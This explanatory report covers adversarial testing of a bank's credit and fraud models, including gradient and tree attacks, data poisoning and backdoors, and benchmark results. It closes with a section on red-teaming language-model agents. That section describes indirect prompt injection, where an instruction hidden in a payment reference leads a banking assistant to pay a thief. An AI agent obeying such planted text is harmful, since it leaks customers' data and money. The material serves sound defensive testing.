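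Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, avoid this by altering the raw payment and then updating the features calculated from it. For example, if a card has spent €1,200 in the past hour, including the current payment of €100, cutting that payment to €50 reduces the hourly total to €1,150. Changing a payment's time is harder, because different earlier payments then fall within the hour. Melo and colleagues estimate those effects with look-up tables and small auxiliary models, and drop the features they cannot estimate well.

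A small change in the numbers can also be a large change in meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues give the example of an applicant whose status goes from "employed" to "unemployed". Only one field changes, but the loan becomes riskier. Paying off most of a credit card can lower the risk, so a model that then approves the loan may be right. The tester has found an error only if the decision changed while the underlying risk stayed the same.

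### Building the rules into the attack

One way to obtain feasible attacks is to run an unrestricted attack and then discard the invalid records. This is easy, but the small number left mainly reflects how bad the attack is at producing valid records. Zeng and colleagues compare this method with an attack that follows the validity rules at every step. On one set of loan data, with the same budget, discarding invalid records left about four valid successes, while following the rules throughout produced more than 2,800.

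The tester multiplies each proposed change by a mask, a list with a 1 for every field the attacker can change and a 0 for every other field, so that the fixed fields stay the same. Niewzwaag, Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring*, let their simulated applicants change income, debt-to-income ratio, card balance, card utilisation, loan purpose and postcode. A mask alone does not keep related fields consistent, so a tester who allowed changes to these fields would have to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio whenever income changed.

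Rules can also be added to the search as penalties. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025) describes CAPGD, a method that translates each rule into a function the attack uses as it searches. If open accounts may not exceed total accounts, for instance, the penalty could be zero while the rule holds and grow with the excess once it is broken. The penalty steers the attack back toward valid records but doesn't rule out violations, so a final check is still necessary.

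### One step along the gradient

The fastest test needs the model's gradient, a list of slopes that show how quickly the loss rises or falls as each field increases. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It moves every field by the same amount, ε, in whichever direction increases the loss:

altered record = x + ε × sign(gradient of the loss)

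Suppose Aldermoor has a simple scorecard alongside its neural network. The scorecard calculates

z = 1.2u − 0.9i − 0.6a − 0.2

and refuses the loan if z is above 0. Here u is utilisation (the share of the applicant's credit limit in use), i is income and a is the age of the account, all standardised. An applicant with u = 0.6, i = −0.1 and a = −0.2 scores 0.72 + 0.09 + 0.12 − 0.2 = 0.73, a clear refusal.

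The tester sets ε at 0.3. Utilisation has a positive weight, so the tester lowers it to 0.3. Income and account age have negative weights, so the tester raises them to 0.2 and 0.1. The new score is 0.36 − 0.18 − 0.06 − 0.2 = −0.08, and the scorecard approves the loan.

But an applicant cannot make an account older. With a held at −0.2, the score is 0.36 − 0.18 + 0.12 − 0.2 = 0.10, so the refusal stands and this applicant could not use the weakness found in the first test. The mask also increases the movement needed to flip the decision. With all three fields free, each must move by just over 0.27, which is 0.73 divided by 2.7, the sum of the weights' sizes. Without account age, that sum is 2.1, and the other two fields must each move by about 0.35.

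For this scorecard, no change within the budget can do better than FGSM. Each field contributes separately to z, so the best direction for income is the same whatever happens to utilisation. The slopes are also constant, so moving each field as far as the budget allows has the greatest effect. Goodfellow and colleagues make the same point about logistic regression, which converts a linear score like z into a probability.

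The slope of a neural network's score changes as the record's fields change. Suppose the score depends on one standardised field h as z = 10(h − 0.1)² − 0.05, and scores above 0 are refused. An applicant with h = 0 scores 0.05 and is narrowly refused. The slope there is negative, so raising h slightly lowers the score, but a single step of 0.3 overshoots the minimum and raises the score to 0.35. A step of 0.05 would have given −0.025, an approval that a tester using only the larger step would miss.

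Goodfellow and colleagues also explain why models with many inputs can be vulnerable to tiny changes. A step of 0.3 in three fields whose weights average 0.9 in size moves the score by 0.81, while a step of only 0.01 in 100 such fields moves it by 0.9. A bank's model may well have hundreds of inputs, but only those an attacker controls count in this calculation.

### Many small steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and recalculates the gradient each time. If a step takes the record outside the allowed set, the method moves it back to the nearest allowed point, which is the "projection" in the name. In the example above, PGD with steps of 0.05 would reach the approval on its first step.

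This kind of search can still stop at a local maximum, where every small change lowers the loss even though a record with a higher loss exists elsewhere. Testers therefore restart it from random points within the budget. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 restarts on each of five images and found that the final losses clustered closely. They took this as evidence that other gradient-based methods would not do much better, but acknowledged that isolated worse cases could exist. Images can be changed much more smoothly than loan applications, which contain categories and linked totals, so a bank should be cautious about applying the finding to its own models.

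An attack's settings matter as much as its method. Niewzwaag and colleagues use 40 steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.1, after scaling each continuous field from 0 to 1, so the attack can change a field by up to a tenth of its range. If one borrower in the data earned €2 million, the attack could add about €200,000 to any applicant's income, which no loan officer would believe. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (Baviskar, 2025) uses ten steps of 0.01 within a budget of 0.05 and a "plausibility projector" that returns values to their permitted ranges. A bank would do better to set a separate limit for each field, in euros or years, and convert it to the model's scale.

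DeepFool, another gradient method in the tests by Niewzwaag and colleagues, needs no preset limit on the size of the change. It treats the model as linear near the record, calculates the smallest change to the record that would flip the simplified model's decision, makes that change and repeats. This estimates how close an applicant is to the model's decision boundary.

### Searching without a gradient

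If the tester sees only the model's outputs, or the model has no useful gradient, the tester can try changes to the input and observe how the output responds. Melo and colleagues compare several ways of doing this on a card-fraud model. Random search picks fields and new values at random. Coordinate descent works through the fields one at a time in random order and keeps any change that lowers the fraud score. Greedy search tries a range of values for every field in each round, then makes the single best change.

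Greedy search found the most successful attacks at nearly every budget, but it needs many more scores per round. It can also get stuck when two changes work only together. Lowering the amount might have no effect unless the payment also moves to a different hour, so a search that requires an improvement at every step would stop too soon. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* also describes MOEVA, which searches for records that simultaneously fool the model, stay close to the original and break few or no rules.

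These searches are much easier when the model returns exact scores. If it returns only "approved" or "declined", the tester must first find a record that gets the opposite decision and then work back towards the original. Zeng and colleagues use Square Attack as their main gradient-free method. They use HopSkipJump, which needs only decisions, as a partial cross-check because running it everywhere would have taken too much computation.

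### Attacking a substitute

An outsider with few chances to query a bank's model might build a substitute. The tester imitates this by training a second model on similar data, finding records that fool it, and trying them on the bank's model, the target. The method relies on transferability, the tendency of adversarial examples that fool one model to fool another. Dyrmishi and colleagues define the transfer rate as the share of records that fool the target, out of those that fooled the substitute. If 200 altered payments get past the substitute and 70 of them also get past Aldermoor's fraud model, the transfer rate is 35%.

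The result of an adversarial test depends on what the simulated attacker knows. Carminati and colleagues set out four cases. The white-box attacker has the model and its training data. The grey-box attacker knows how the bank calculates its features but not which model it uses. A third attacker has the bank's data but knows nothing about its system, and a fourth has only data from elsewhere and a month of the victim's past transactions. A bank that tests more than one case can see which secrets protect it. For example, if the fourth attacker succeeds nearly as often as the second, hiding the feature list adds little security.

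### Tests for decision trees

FGSM and PGD do not work on Aldermoor's fraud model because they rely on gradients. The model is built from trees, whose scores change only in jumps, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere. A tester who ran FGSM on it would see no successful attacks and might wrongly report that the model is very robust. Zeng and colleagues do not treat such results as valid estimates, and judge their tree models mainly by methods that need no gradient.

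For a single tree, the smallest change that flips a decision can be found exactly. The checks on the route to each leaf define a box, which is a range of values for each field. The smallest change is the one that moves the payment into the nearest box with a different decision. Suppose a tree holds a payment if the amount is above €300 and the card has already been used for more than three payments that day. The test payment is for €320, and the card has five earlier payments. One releasing leaf covers amounts up to €300, which is €20 away. Another covers larger amounts with at most three earlier payments, which is two payments away. Dividing by standard deviations of €80 and two payments gives distances of 0.25 and 1.0, so the smallest change is to cut the amount by €20. Chen and colleagues show that the time this takes grows only in proportion to the size of the tree.

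When a model adds up the scores of many trees, the leaves also have to be compatible. If the most favourable leaf in one tree requires an amount below €300 and the most favourable leaf in another requires more than €350, no payment can reach both. The tester has to find one leaf from each tree so that a single payment can reach them all and their total score leads the model to release it. With 100 trees of eight leaves each, there are 8^100 combinations, including the incompatible ones. The problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (2020) lists some exceptions, including ensembles in which each tree makes only one check.

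Testers can use a mixed-integer linear program, a standard optimisation method, to find the exact smallest change to a record that would alter the model's decision. According to *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (2019), this method can minimise any linear cost function, so a bank could weight a new card more heavily than a different amount. One record may take up to an hour. Chen and colleagues developed a faster method that calculates a distance within which no attack can succeed. On a 200-tree model for handwritten digits, it took 12.6 seconds per example, while the exact solver took about ten minutes.

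A bank testing thousands of payments may not need the exact answer. *Faster Repeated Evasion Attacks in Tree Ensembles* (2024) notes that an approximate answer is often enough, and describes a greedy search that moves from leaf to leaf. Aldermoor could run a fast search on every payment in its test set and use the exact solver only for large payments where the fast search failed to flip the model's decision.

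All these tests start from a particular record. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the whole input space into regions where the model's output is constant. It then estimates how many regions contain records whose score would change substantially if only certain chosen fields changed. The estimate has a guaranteed margin of error at a stated level of confidence. The paper uses fields such as gender or race to test fairness, but a bank could choose the fields an applicant controls. The benchmarks used 10 to 100 trees, each three to six checks deep. The method counts all regions equally, so a high count may come partly from regions where no real customer falls.

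| Method | What the tester needs | Suitable models | If it finds no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | The gradient, usually from the model's weights | Linear models, neural networks | Proof for a linear model; weak evidence for a network |
| PGD | The gradient | Neural networks | Stronger evidence, but no proof |
| Search using scores | The score after each attempt | Any | Evidence that depends on the number of attempts |
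| Search using decisions | Only "approved" or "declined", many times | Any | Weak evidence if attempts are limited |
| Substitute model | Similar data and a few attempts on the real model | Any | Evidence about that substitute only |
| Exact tree search | Every tree and threshold | Decision trees | Proof, if the search finishes |

### Measuring the result

Testers most often report the attack success rate, but they have to decide which records to count. Suppose Aldermoor tests its loan model on 1,000 past borrowers who defaulted. The model refuses 800 and approves 200. The tester attacks the 800 and gets 120 of them approved, so the attack success rate is 15%. Accuracy under attack is the share of all 1,000 that the model still gets right, which is 680, or 68%. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that the two figures add up to 100% only if the model classified every record in the test set correctly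 before the attack.

If only 30 of the 120 altered applications are feasible, the success rate that matters to the bank falls to 3.75%. Zeng and colleagues also report the feasible share of the flipped records, which is 25% here. That share can mislead on its own, because an attack that flips only two records scores 100% if both are feasible.

Accuracy is a poor measure for fraud because fraud is rare. In one card data set that Zeng and colleagues use, 0.17% of payments are fraudulent, so a model that released every payment would be 99.83% accurate. They rely on precision (the share of flagged payments that are fraudulent) and recall (the share of fraud that the model flags), and combine the two across all thresholds. A bank should also report both at the threshold it uses.

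The next measure is how difficult the attack is. Melo and colleagues interviewed fraud specialists and scored each type of change in points. Disguising the network scores 3 points and giving a false location scores 4. Shifting the time scores up to 18, changing the amount scores up to 26, and switching to an entirely different card scores 49. The tester then plots the attack's success rate against the points available to the attacker. Two models may both fail half the time at 80 points, but if one also fails half the time at 10, it is much easier to exploit. Melo and colleagues call their values illustrative, so a bank would need its own.

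Ranking attacks by money lost can give quite a different order from ranking them by success rate. An attack that works 20% of the time on €50 payments takes an average of €10 per attempt, while one that works 2% of the time on €5,000 payments takes €100. For loans, Baviskar calculates expected loss as the probability of default × the share of the loan lost on default × the amount owed, and also reports the loss that a portfolio would exceed only 5% of the time and the average loss in those worst cases.

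For the probability of default in this formula, the tester should use the model's estimate from before the attack or, better, what actually happened, because the attack is meant to lower that estimate. Suppose the bank would lose 60% of a €10,000 loan after a default. If an applicant manipulates the estimate from 0.09 to 0.07, the calculated expected loss falls from €540 to €420, although the applicant is no safer. Aldermoor knows that the 30 borrowers behind its feasible attacks defaulted, so approving them would have cost €6,000 each, or €180,000 in total.

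### A failed attack and a certificate

If PGD fails to flip a refusal, a better search might still succeed. A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within a stated bound can flip the decision. For the scorecard, the proof is simple. With account age fixed and a budget of 0.3, the score can fall by at most 0.3 × 2.1 = 0.63. The applicant started at 0.73, so no combination of changes to income and utilisation within the budget can turn that refusal into an approval.

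For more complicated models, the two methods set upper and lower limits on the smallest change that flips a decision. A successful attack at a distance of 0.25 proves that this change is no larger than 0.25. A verifier, the program that looks for certificates, might prove that no change within 0.10 flips the decision. The smallest change then lies between 0.10 and 0.25, and Chen and colleagues try to narrow that gap by raising the lower number. For a set of 1,000 refusals at one budget, the tester might report 600 certified, 250 flipped and 150 unresolved. Counting the unresolved cases as safe would overstate the model's robustness.

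Verifiers often ignore the rules about valid records and prove their result for every combination of values within the bound. The resulting certificate therefore covers every feasible attack within the bound, but a verifier may fail to certify a record because of a combination that no real applicant could have. Each certificate applies to one record and one version of the model, so it no longer applies after retraining. It also doesn't cover changes beyond its bound. For example, a certificate for small changes in the amount doesn't cover a fraudster switching to a different stolen card, which changes many fields at once.

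### Setting up the test

Aldermoor should run these attacks on a copy of the production model. If testers sent altered payments through the live system, they could delay real customers, distort the card histories that the model uses and leave false examples in its next training set. The copy needs the same weights, feature calculations and thresholds as the original. For example, an attack that lowers a payment's score from 0.06 to 0.04 succeeds against a threshold of 0.05 but fails if the bank has since lowered the threshold to 0.03.

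The test should also include everything else that affects the decision. Suppose 200 of 1,000 altered payments get past the model, but a fixed rule against unfamiliar devices stops 50 of them. The attack success rate is 20% against the model alone and 15% against the model and rule together. The bank can include loan officers in the test by mixing altered applications with ordinary ones and not telling the officers which are which. Since Aldermoor approves small loans automatically, the tester should also check whether an applicant can avoid human review by asking for a smaller loan.

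Real attackers also have limited chances to learn. Lunghi, Simitsis and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Learning in Real-World Fraud Detection*, note that every stolen card costs money and that automatic checks limit how often each card can be used. Feedback is unreliable because an investigator may block a card after a payment has gone through. The model may also change in the meantime. A tester could give the simulated attacker 20 cards with three attempts each, reveal only the outcomes a fraudster would see, and block cards on the bank's usual schedule. Repeating the attack without these limits shows how much protection they provide, and so how much would be lost if an attacker obtained thousands of cards.

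Finally, somebody else must be able to repeat the test. For each run, Zeng and colleagues log the data set, model, defence, attack method, budget and random seed (the number that fixes a program's chance choices), along with any validity rules that the altered records broke. Aldermoor should also keep the altered records from attacks that succeeded and try them on every later version of the model. The bank must still search for new attacks each time, because retraining changes where the model is weak, and a version that resists all of last quarter's attacks may fail against new ones.

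## What have such tests found in credit and fraud models?

Researchers have fooled almost every credit and fraud model they have tested, but the damage they report varies widely. Under attack, some loan models miss a few more defaulters, while others rank borrowers worse than chance. Much of the difference comes from which fields the tests let the simulated attacker change, by how much, and whether the altered record has to be valid.

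### One model, several verdicts

Zeng and colleagues built FraudBench to measure how much those choices matter. An earlier benchmark, *TabularBench*, tested only deep-learning models for tabular data, but the banks in the ECB workshops relied mainly on tree-based models. FraudBench uses four public data sets: European card payments, online payments (IEEE-CIS), simulated card payments (Sparkov), and loans from Lending Club, an American platform that matched borrowers with individual lenders. It tests a small neural network, a boosted-tree model, and an ensemble that averages the predictions of those two and a logistic regression.

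In the main test, a white-box attacker could change each standardised input to the neural network by up to 0.1, or a tenth of a standard deviation for income. The table shows how the network performed as the rules changed. Each score combines precision and recall across all thresholds. A perfect model scores 1, and a random ranking scores roughly the share of bad cases in the data, which is 0.20 for the loans. The number in brackets is how many altered records were valid and flipped the decision, averaged over three runs.

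| Data | No attack | Any change allowed | Invalid records discarded afterwards | Validity rules built into the attack | Rules built in, and only changeable fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club loans | 0.308 | 0.105 (4) | 0.306 (4) | 0.105 (2,071) | 0.105 (2,832) |
| Online payments | 0.433 | 0.075 (0) | 0.433 (0) | 0.079 (94) | 0.412 (4) |
| Simulated card payments | 0.626 | 0.005 (0) | 0.626 (0) | 0.440 (17) | 0.501 (13) |
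| European card payments | 0.683 | 0.598 (0) | 0.598 (0) | Not run | Not run |

On the loan data, an attacker who can change any field lowers the model's score to about half that of a random ranking, but almost none of the altered loans are valid. A tester who discards the invalid ones sees a score of 0.306, nearly the same as with no attack, and would probably pass the model. An attack that recalculates the instalment at every step produces valid changes that flip the model's decision on 2,071 of the roughly 26,800 loans in the test set. Restricting that attack to the fields a borrower controls raises the count to 2,832.

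The attacker fools the model about equally often with or without the restriction on fields. Before the restriction, 73.2% of the flipped records were valid, so there were about 2,071 / 0.732, or 2,830, flips in total. The attacker seems to do better with fewer fields only because the restriction stopped the attack from breaking rules. The restriction didn't make the model harder to fool because the model relies heavily on fields that borrowers control. However, the count covers any change of decision, so it may include good borrowers whom the attack made look risky, which no applicant would want.

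On the online payments, the same restriction cuts the valid flips from 94 to 4, and the score recovers most of its loss. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to useful information in fields that the attacker cannot change. A bank could test its own model with and without the restriction to see how much of its protection comes from data that customers can't change.

The payment results may understate the risk, because this attacker apparently could not change a card's type. When a change produces a mix of card types, the attack keeps only the type with the largest value. With a budget of 0.1, the true type's value stays at or above 0.9 and every other type's value stays at or below 0.1, so the attack always restores the original type. A real fraudster with several stolen cards could switch to a card of another type.

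The rules also affect which model looks best. Zeng and colleagues compared all three models using Square Attack, which needs only the models' output scores. On the online payments, the neural network held up best and the boosted trees worst when any change was allowed. The order reversed after the testers discarded invalid records, but performance was then so close to performance without an attack that the second ranking mostly reflects ordinary accuracy. They did not run the rule-following attack on the trees, so the benchmark does not show which model would best resist feasible attacks.

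The trees' results depend on the attack, too. On the European card payments, the boosted trees scored 0.774 under Square Attack and 0.002 under HopSkipJump, which needs only the model's decisions. HopSkipJump is designed to search for the nearest record that gets the opposite decision, with no fixed limit on the size of the change, so larger changes may explain part of the gap. The test set contained only about ten frauds, because the researchers used a tenth of the data and kept a fifth of that for testing. Each missed fraud therefore lowers recall by about ten percentage points.

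Adversarial training, which adds altered records with their correct labels to the training data, worked best of the defences in FraudBench. Under the strictest rules, it raised the network's score from 0.105 to 0.316 on the loans, from 0.412 to 0.453 on the online payments and from 0.501 to 0.577 on the simulated payments. It did not help on the European payments. Clipping extreme values before they reach the model did not help on the loans and lowered the other scores, probably because a change of a tenth of a standard deviation rarely makes a value extreme. Averaging several models did not protect them either, and the ensemble scored only 0.030 on the online payments.

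### Loan applicants who change only what they report

Niewzwaag and colleagues found milder damage on Lending Club data. They used 396,030 loans and three models: a logistic regression, a neural network and a transformer (the design behind language models) adapted to tables. Their main measure, the AUC, is the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random borrower who repaid. All three models had an AUC of about 0.90 before the four attacks, which lowered it to between 0.855 and 0.878.

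The share of defaulters the transformer caught fell more sharply, from 76% without an attack to 66% under FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, and 51% under DeepFool, which looks for the smallest change that flips a decision. The neural network's share fell only from 77% to 75% under DeepFool. PGD, the attack with many small steps, did no more damage to the logistic regression than FGSM, as expected mathematically for a linear model.

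This study and FraudBench both set their budget at 0.1, but here that means a tenth of a field's whole range, while in FraudBench it means a tenth of a standard deviation. For income in this study's raw data, where borrowers earned $74,000 on average, the first would be $870,000 and the second about $6,200. The study's actual limit was probably lower than $870,000 because the researchers removed some outliers first.

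The larger budget still did less harm, probably because the attacker controlled less. The gradient attacks altered only the applications of people who later defaulted, and could not change the loan amount or term. Zeng and colleagues treat both as fields a borrower can influence. Applicants do choose how much to borrow, so a bank that copied the narrower list would leave out one of the easiest fields to change.

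Niewzwaag and colleagues then retrained each model on a mixture of 80% ordinary and 20% altered records, and tested it against every attack. The fourth attack, salt-and-pepper noise, sets some fields to their highest or lowest values and swaps some categories. The table shows the percentage of defaulters that the transformer caught.

| Training data | No attack | FGSM | DeepFool | Salt-and-pepper noise |
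|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary records only | 75.9 | 65.6 | 50.5 | 73.9 |
| With FGSM records | 68.4 | 94.4 | 64.6 | 66.4 |
| With DeepFool records | 72.2 | 71.1 | 70.7 | 70.6 |
| With noisy records | 72.5 | 62.5 | 46.7 | 70.3 |
| With a mixture of attacks | 75.0 | 95.4 | 75.6 | 72.8 |

After FGSM training, the model caught 94% of the defaulters who used FGSM but only 68% of those who changed nothing. It had partly learned to recognise the attack, which Niewzwaag and colleagues explain by the fixed amount by which FGSM shifts the changeable fields. Someone who inflated their income by a different amount would not produce the same shift. The test also was not the worst case for the retrained model, because defaulters were caught less often when they left their records unchanged.

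The gains from DeepFool training are smaller but more believable, because DeepFool makes only the change needed to cross the decision boundary and so leaves no fixed pattern. Training on DeepFool examples raised the share of defaulters caught under DeepFool attack from 51% to 71%.

Training against one attack did not always protect against others. FGSM training helped against DeepFool but made the transformer worse against salt-and-pepper noise. Training on a mixture of attacks gave the most balanced results, and the researchers found the same overall pattern on loans from Prosper, another lending platform. This supports training on several attacks, but the mixed model was tested only against the kinds it had trained on, so the experiment doesn't show that it would withstand a new kind.

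Niewzwaag and colleagues conclude that adversarial training need not harm the two more complex models on ordinary data. The transformer's accuracy on that data supports this, rising from 82.4% to 84.6% after FGSM training, but the share of defaulters it caught in that data fell by more than seven percentage points. Most borrowers repay, so a model can become more accurate by refusing fewer people, even if it misses more of those who default. Since the AUC barely moved, a lender might recover some of the loss by adjusting the decision threshold, but it would need to test this.

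### Attacks that carry over between fraud models

An attacker who cannot see a bank's model may still fool it with records designed to fool a different model. In *Foe for Fraud*, Fok, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested this on the European card payments that FraudBench also uses. With full access to a logistic regression, they used FGSM to cut its recall from 92% to 56%. They then tried the 36 successful records on a random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, and 34 fooled it too.

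The test conditions made the alarming 94% transfer rate easier to reach. Both models had learned from the same data, and the attacker shifted every field by 2.2, including 28 anonymised fields that each combine several hidden details of a payment. Nobody outside the bank that supplied the data can tell whether a real purchase could produce the new values. Fok and colleagues did not test a defence.

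Recall stopped falling at 56%, however large the change became, which suggests a problem with the attack itself. In a logistic regression, a bigger step in the right direction always lowers the score, so a big enough step should make the model miss every fraud. Rounding may be the cause. If the model's predicted probability of fraud rounds to exactly 1, the calculated gradient is zero and the attack leaves the record unchanged. The 56% would then overstate the model's resistance.

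In an older study, from 2020, Carminati and colleagues used a more realistic attacker. They tested several fraud detectors on about a million real transfers made by a banking group's customers between 2012 and 2015. Experts had removed the fraud from the data, and the researchers added synthetic fraud, based on common schemes, which made up about 1% of transfers. The attacker watched a victim's account for a month, trained a substitute detector and submitted only the transfers that the substitute accepted.

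Between 60% and 100% of these transfers evaded the bank's detector, depending on the detector's design. More knowledge did not significantly help the attacker unless it was complete, so a bank probably gains more from protecting the model itself than from hiding the list of features it uses.

### Wrong probabilities and estimated losses

A bank also uses a credit model's probabilities to set prices and reserves, so an attack can do harm without changing a lending decision. In Baviskar's test of a neural network that predicts credit default, a PGD attack with a budget of 0.05 lowered the AUC from 0.735 to 0.658. It also raised the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual default rates, from 4.5 to 8.1 percentage points.

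The attack raised the model's estimate of expected loss on the portfolio by about 5%, and its estimate of the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 0.7%. Actual losses on the same loans would have been unchanged. The attack also pushed each prediction away from the true outcome. If most borrowers in the data repaid, as is usual, this would mainly make good borrowers look riskier and so raise the estimate. A dishonest applicant would try to look less risky, which would lower it.

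Adversarial training improved calibration much more than ranking. It reduced the calibration error under attack to about 3 points, but raised the AUC under attack only from 0.658 to 0.666. The AUC on ordinary data rose by the same amount, from 0.735 to 0.743, so the attack still lowered the AUC by about 0.077, as it had before retraining.

Baviskar also compared explanations of the model's decisions before and after the attack. The fields that appeared to drive a decision often changed before the AUC fell much, which might give a bank an early warning. The evidence is thin because the study covers one neural network and does not name its data set. The paper also swaps the two costs in its formula for the decision threshold that minimizes cost. With Aldermoor's costs, the formula as printed would have the bank hold a payment only if its probability of fraud exceeded 0.95, when the correct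 threshold is 0.05. The study found its own thresholds by direct search, so the error may not have affected them.

### Corrupted training data

An attacker trying to poison a fraud model usually cannot edit the bank's labels, but the bank labels any fraud it misses as legitimate. *Fraud Detection Under Siege* (Paladini, Monti and colleagues, 2023) extended the work on Italian bank transfers with an attack that exploits this. The attacker starts with fraudulent transfers that match a victim's habits. The bank includes any it misses in the next round of training, and the attacker then tries larger sums.

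The researchers simulated two months of these attacks against six detectors, each retrained every one or two weeks, with thirty victims at a time. With no knowledge of the bank's system, the attacker stole between €42,000 and €350,000. With complete knowledge, the maximum theft exceeded €1 million and no detector caught any transfers. When the attacker had limited knowledge, the bank eventually protected between 53% and 91% of victims, but often too late to prevent large losses.

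Banks using simpler models generally lost more. An attacker with no knowledge who went for quick gains took €65,000 from a bank using a random forest and €350,000 from one using a support vector machine, which here was a linear classifier.

It is unclear how much of the stolen money was due to poisoning, because every run included retraining. The detectors also compared each transfer with the customer's past transfers, so once the bank had accepted several frauds as legitimate, larger payments looked more normal for that customer even before retraining. Running the same attack against a model that is never retrained would separate the two effects.

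Poisoning of this kind may not show up in a detector's overall performance. Paladini and colleagues note that it weakens the detector only for the chosen victims, and that a noticeable decline might take a long time to appear if the attacker moves slowly.

A more direct kind of poisoning changes the labels. *When AI Meets Wall Street* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which flipping 5% of the labels in insurance-fraud data cut recall from 88% to 47%. The attacker would need access to the label store, and the effect would differ for card payments. Among a million payments with 1,700 frauds, flipping 5% of the labels at random would mark about 85 frauds as genuine and nearly 50,000 genuine payments as fraud. Staff would probably notice a thirtyfold rise in the fraud count, but an attacker who flipped the labels on only those 85 frauds would be much harder to detect.

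Backdoors are even harder to find. *Hiding Backdoors within Event Sequence Data via Poisoning Attacks* (2023) studies models that process a customer's transactions in order. The attacker adds examples with a hidden marker to the training data, aiming for a model that still gives its usual predictions on genuine records. If the attack succeeds fully, a test on ordinary data will not reveal the backdoor.

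Paladini and colleagues tried three kinds of defence. One, searching the training data for unusual records, brought no consistent benefit because the attacker had designed the frauds to look ordinary. Another, adversarial training with FGSM, did not help the neural network either. An attacker with no knowledge stole 13% more on average, and better-informed ones stole 4% to 6% less. FGSM alters the calculated features directly, whereas this attacker chose amounts and times, and the bank calculated the remaining features.

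For the third defence, the researchers altered random legitimate transfers to resemble stealthy fraud, kept those that the detector missed, and added them to its training data labelled as fraud. Against an attacker with no knowledge who wanted quick gains, this cut losses from €265,000 to nothing for the boosted trees and from €273,000 to €151,000 for the neural network. It worked mostly by stopping the first transfers. Once one had got through, the detector was still poor at catching those that followed. For a sixth system, which combined a random forest with an anomaly detector, losses rose by 32% in one setting.

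The defence raised false alarms by between 13% and 83%. Suppose Aldermoor wrongly holds 1,000 genuine payments a day at a cost of €10 each. The defence would add between €1,300 and €8,300 a day, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how often such attackers appear. The defenders also knew roughly how the attack worked. But an attacker with complete knowledge of the system and its defence still stole 18% to 84% less, though they were almost never caught.

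### Where the results conflict

The studies' results differ most on adversarial training. It tripled the score on loans in FraudBench, barely improved ranking under attack in Baviskar's test and did not help against the poisoning attack in the Italian study. How closely the training attack resembled the test attack partly explains these differences. Zeng and colleagues trained and tested with versions of the same method, while the Italian detector was trained with FGSM and tested against a quite different attack. But Baviskar also used PGD for both and gained little, so similarity is not enough. A bank would have to measure the benefit on its own model, including against attacks kept out of training.

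The studies also had different results for random forests. The forest in *Foe for Fraud* accepted 34 of 36 prepared records, while the one in the Italian study was among the detectors best at preventing theft. The attacker in the Italian study learned from older data and controlled little besides the amount and time of a transfer. In the runs where the attacker had limited knowledge, the six detectors accepted between 49% and 83% of the frauds that had passed the attacker's own model. A real outsider might succeed less often, because the attacker's data came from the same bank.

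These tests are less independent than they seem, because several use the same data. FraudBench and *Foe for Fraud* both use a set of card payments that covers two days in 2013 and contains 492 frauds. Both of the larger 2026 studies use Lending Club loans. The Italian transfers are real, but nearly all the fraud among them is synthetic. The only set with genuine fraud cases has 627 transfers from 97 customers. *The Feature Space Illusion* (2026) makes a related criticism of research on blockchain fraud detection, saying that researchers had not tested an important class of models against attackers who must make a profit under real-world constraints.

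None of these experiments attacked a bank's live system. The Italian study comes closest because it includes regular retraining and freezes accounts after an alert, but it has no investigators who might question a transfer the model accepted. The loan studies did not check stated incomes against payslips. Investigators and payslip checks would probably stop some of the attacks that succeeded in these experiments, but no published figure shows how many.

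## How are language-model assistants and agents tested?

Testers can only sample the possible inputs to the assistant, because customers can type anything, in any language, and upload any document. With Aldermoor's loan model, a tester can list the fields an applicant controls and set a limit for each. The assistant's answers also vary between runs, so an attack that fails once may work when repeated.

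The harm from an attack depends on what the assistant can access. If it only answers questions about opening hours, an attacker can do little more than embarrass the bank. If it can read account records, it can leak them, and if it can make payments, it can send money to a thief. A language model that can do such things is usually called an agent. It works in a loop, requesting an action through a software tool, reading the result and choosing the next action until the task is finished. Suppose Aldermoor lets its assistant look up transactions, block cards and make payments. An attacker could then target the assistant without talking to it, by sending a customer €1 with an instruction in the payment reference. The assistant would read the instruction when the customer asked about recent payments. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

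### A test from start to finish

Aldermoor's testers begin by listing the data the assistant must protect and the actions it must never take. For instance, it must not show one customer's balance to another or pay an account the customer did not choose. The testers should be able to check each item in a log or a database.

They then build a copy of the system with invented customers and plant hostile instructions wherever an outsider could put text, including chat messages, uploaded invoices, payment references and web pages. Each test case combines an ordinary task, such as paying an electricity bill, with an attacker's goal, such as transferring money to a particular test account. The attack counts as successful if any money reaches that account.

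One run per case is not enough, because an attack may work on some runs and fail on others. If an attack works with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing it work at least once in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)^n. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of showing up in 20 runs and a 95% chance in 59 runs. *FinHarness* (2026), a study of safety controls for financial agents, ran each case once with the model's randomness set to zero. That makes the results easier to reproduce, but they may not hold for a live assistant with different settings.

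Repeated attempts can make an attack much more likely to succeed. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier model, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th, according to VentureBeat. With extra safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was 57.1%. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, over 99% of attacks would have succeeded within 25 attempts. Some cases must therefore be much harder to break than others, so a tester should report results for each case as well as the average.

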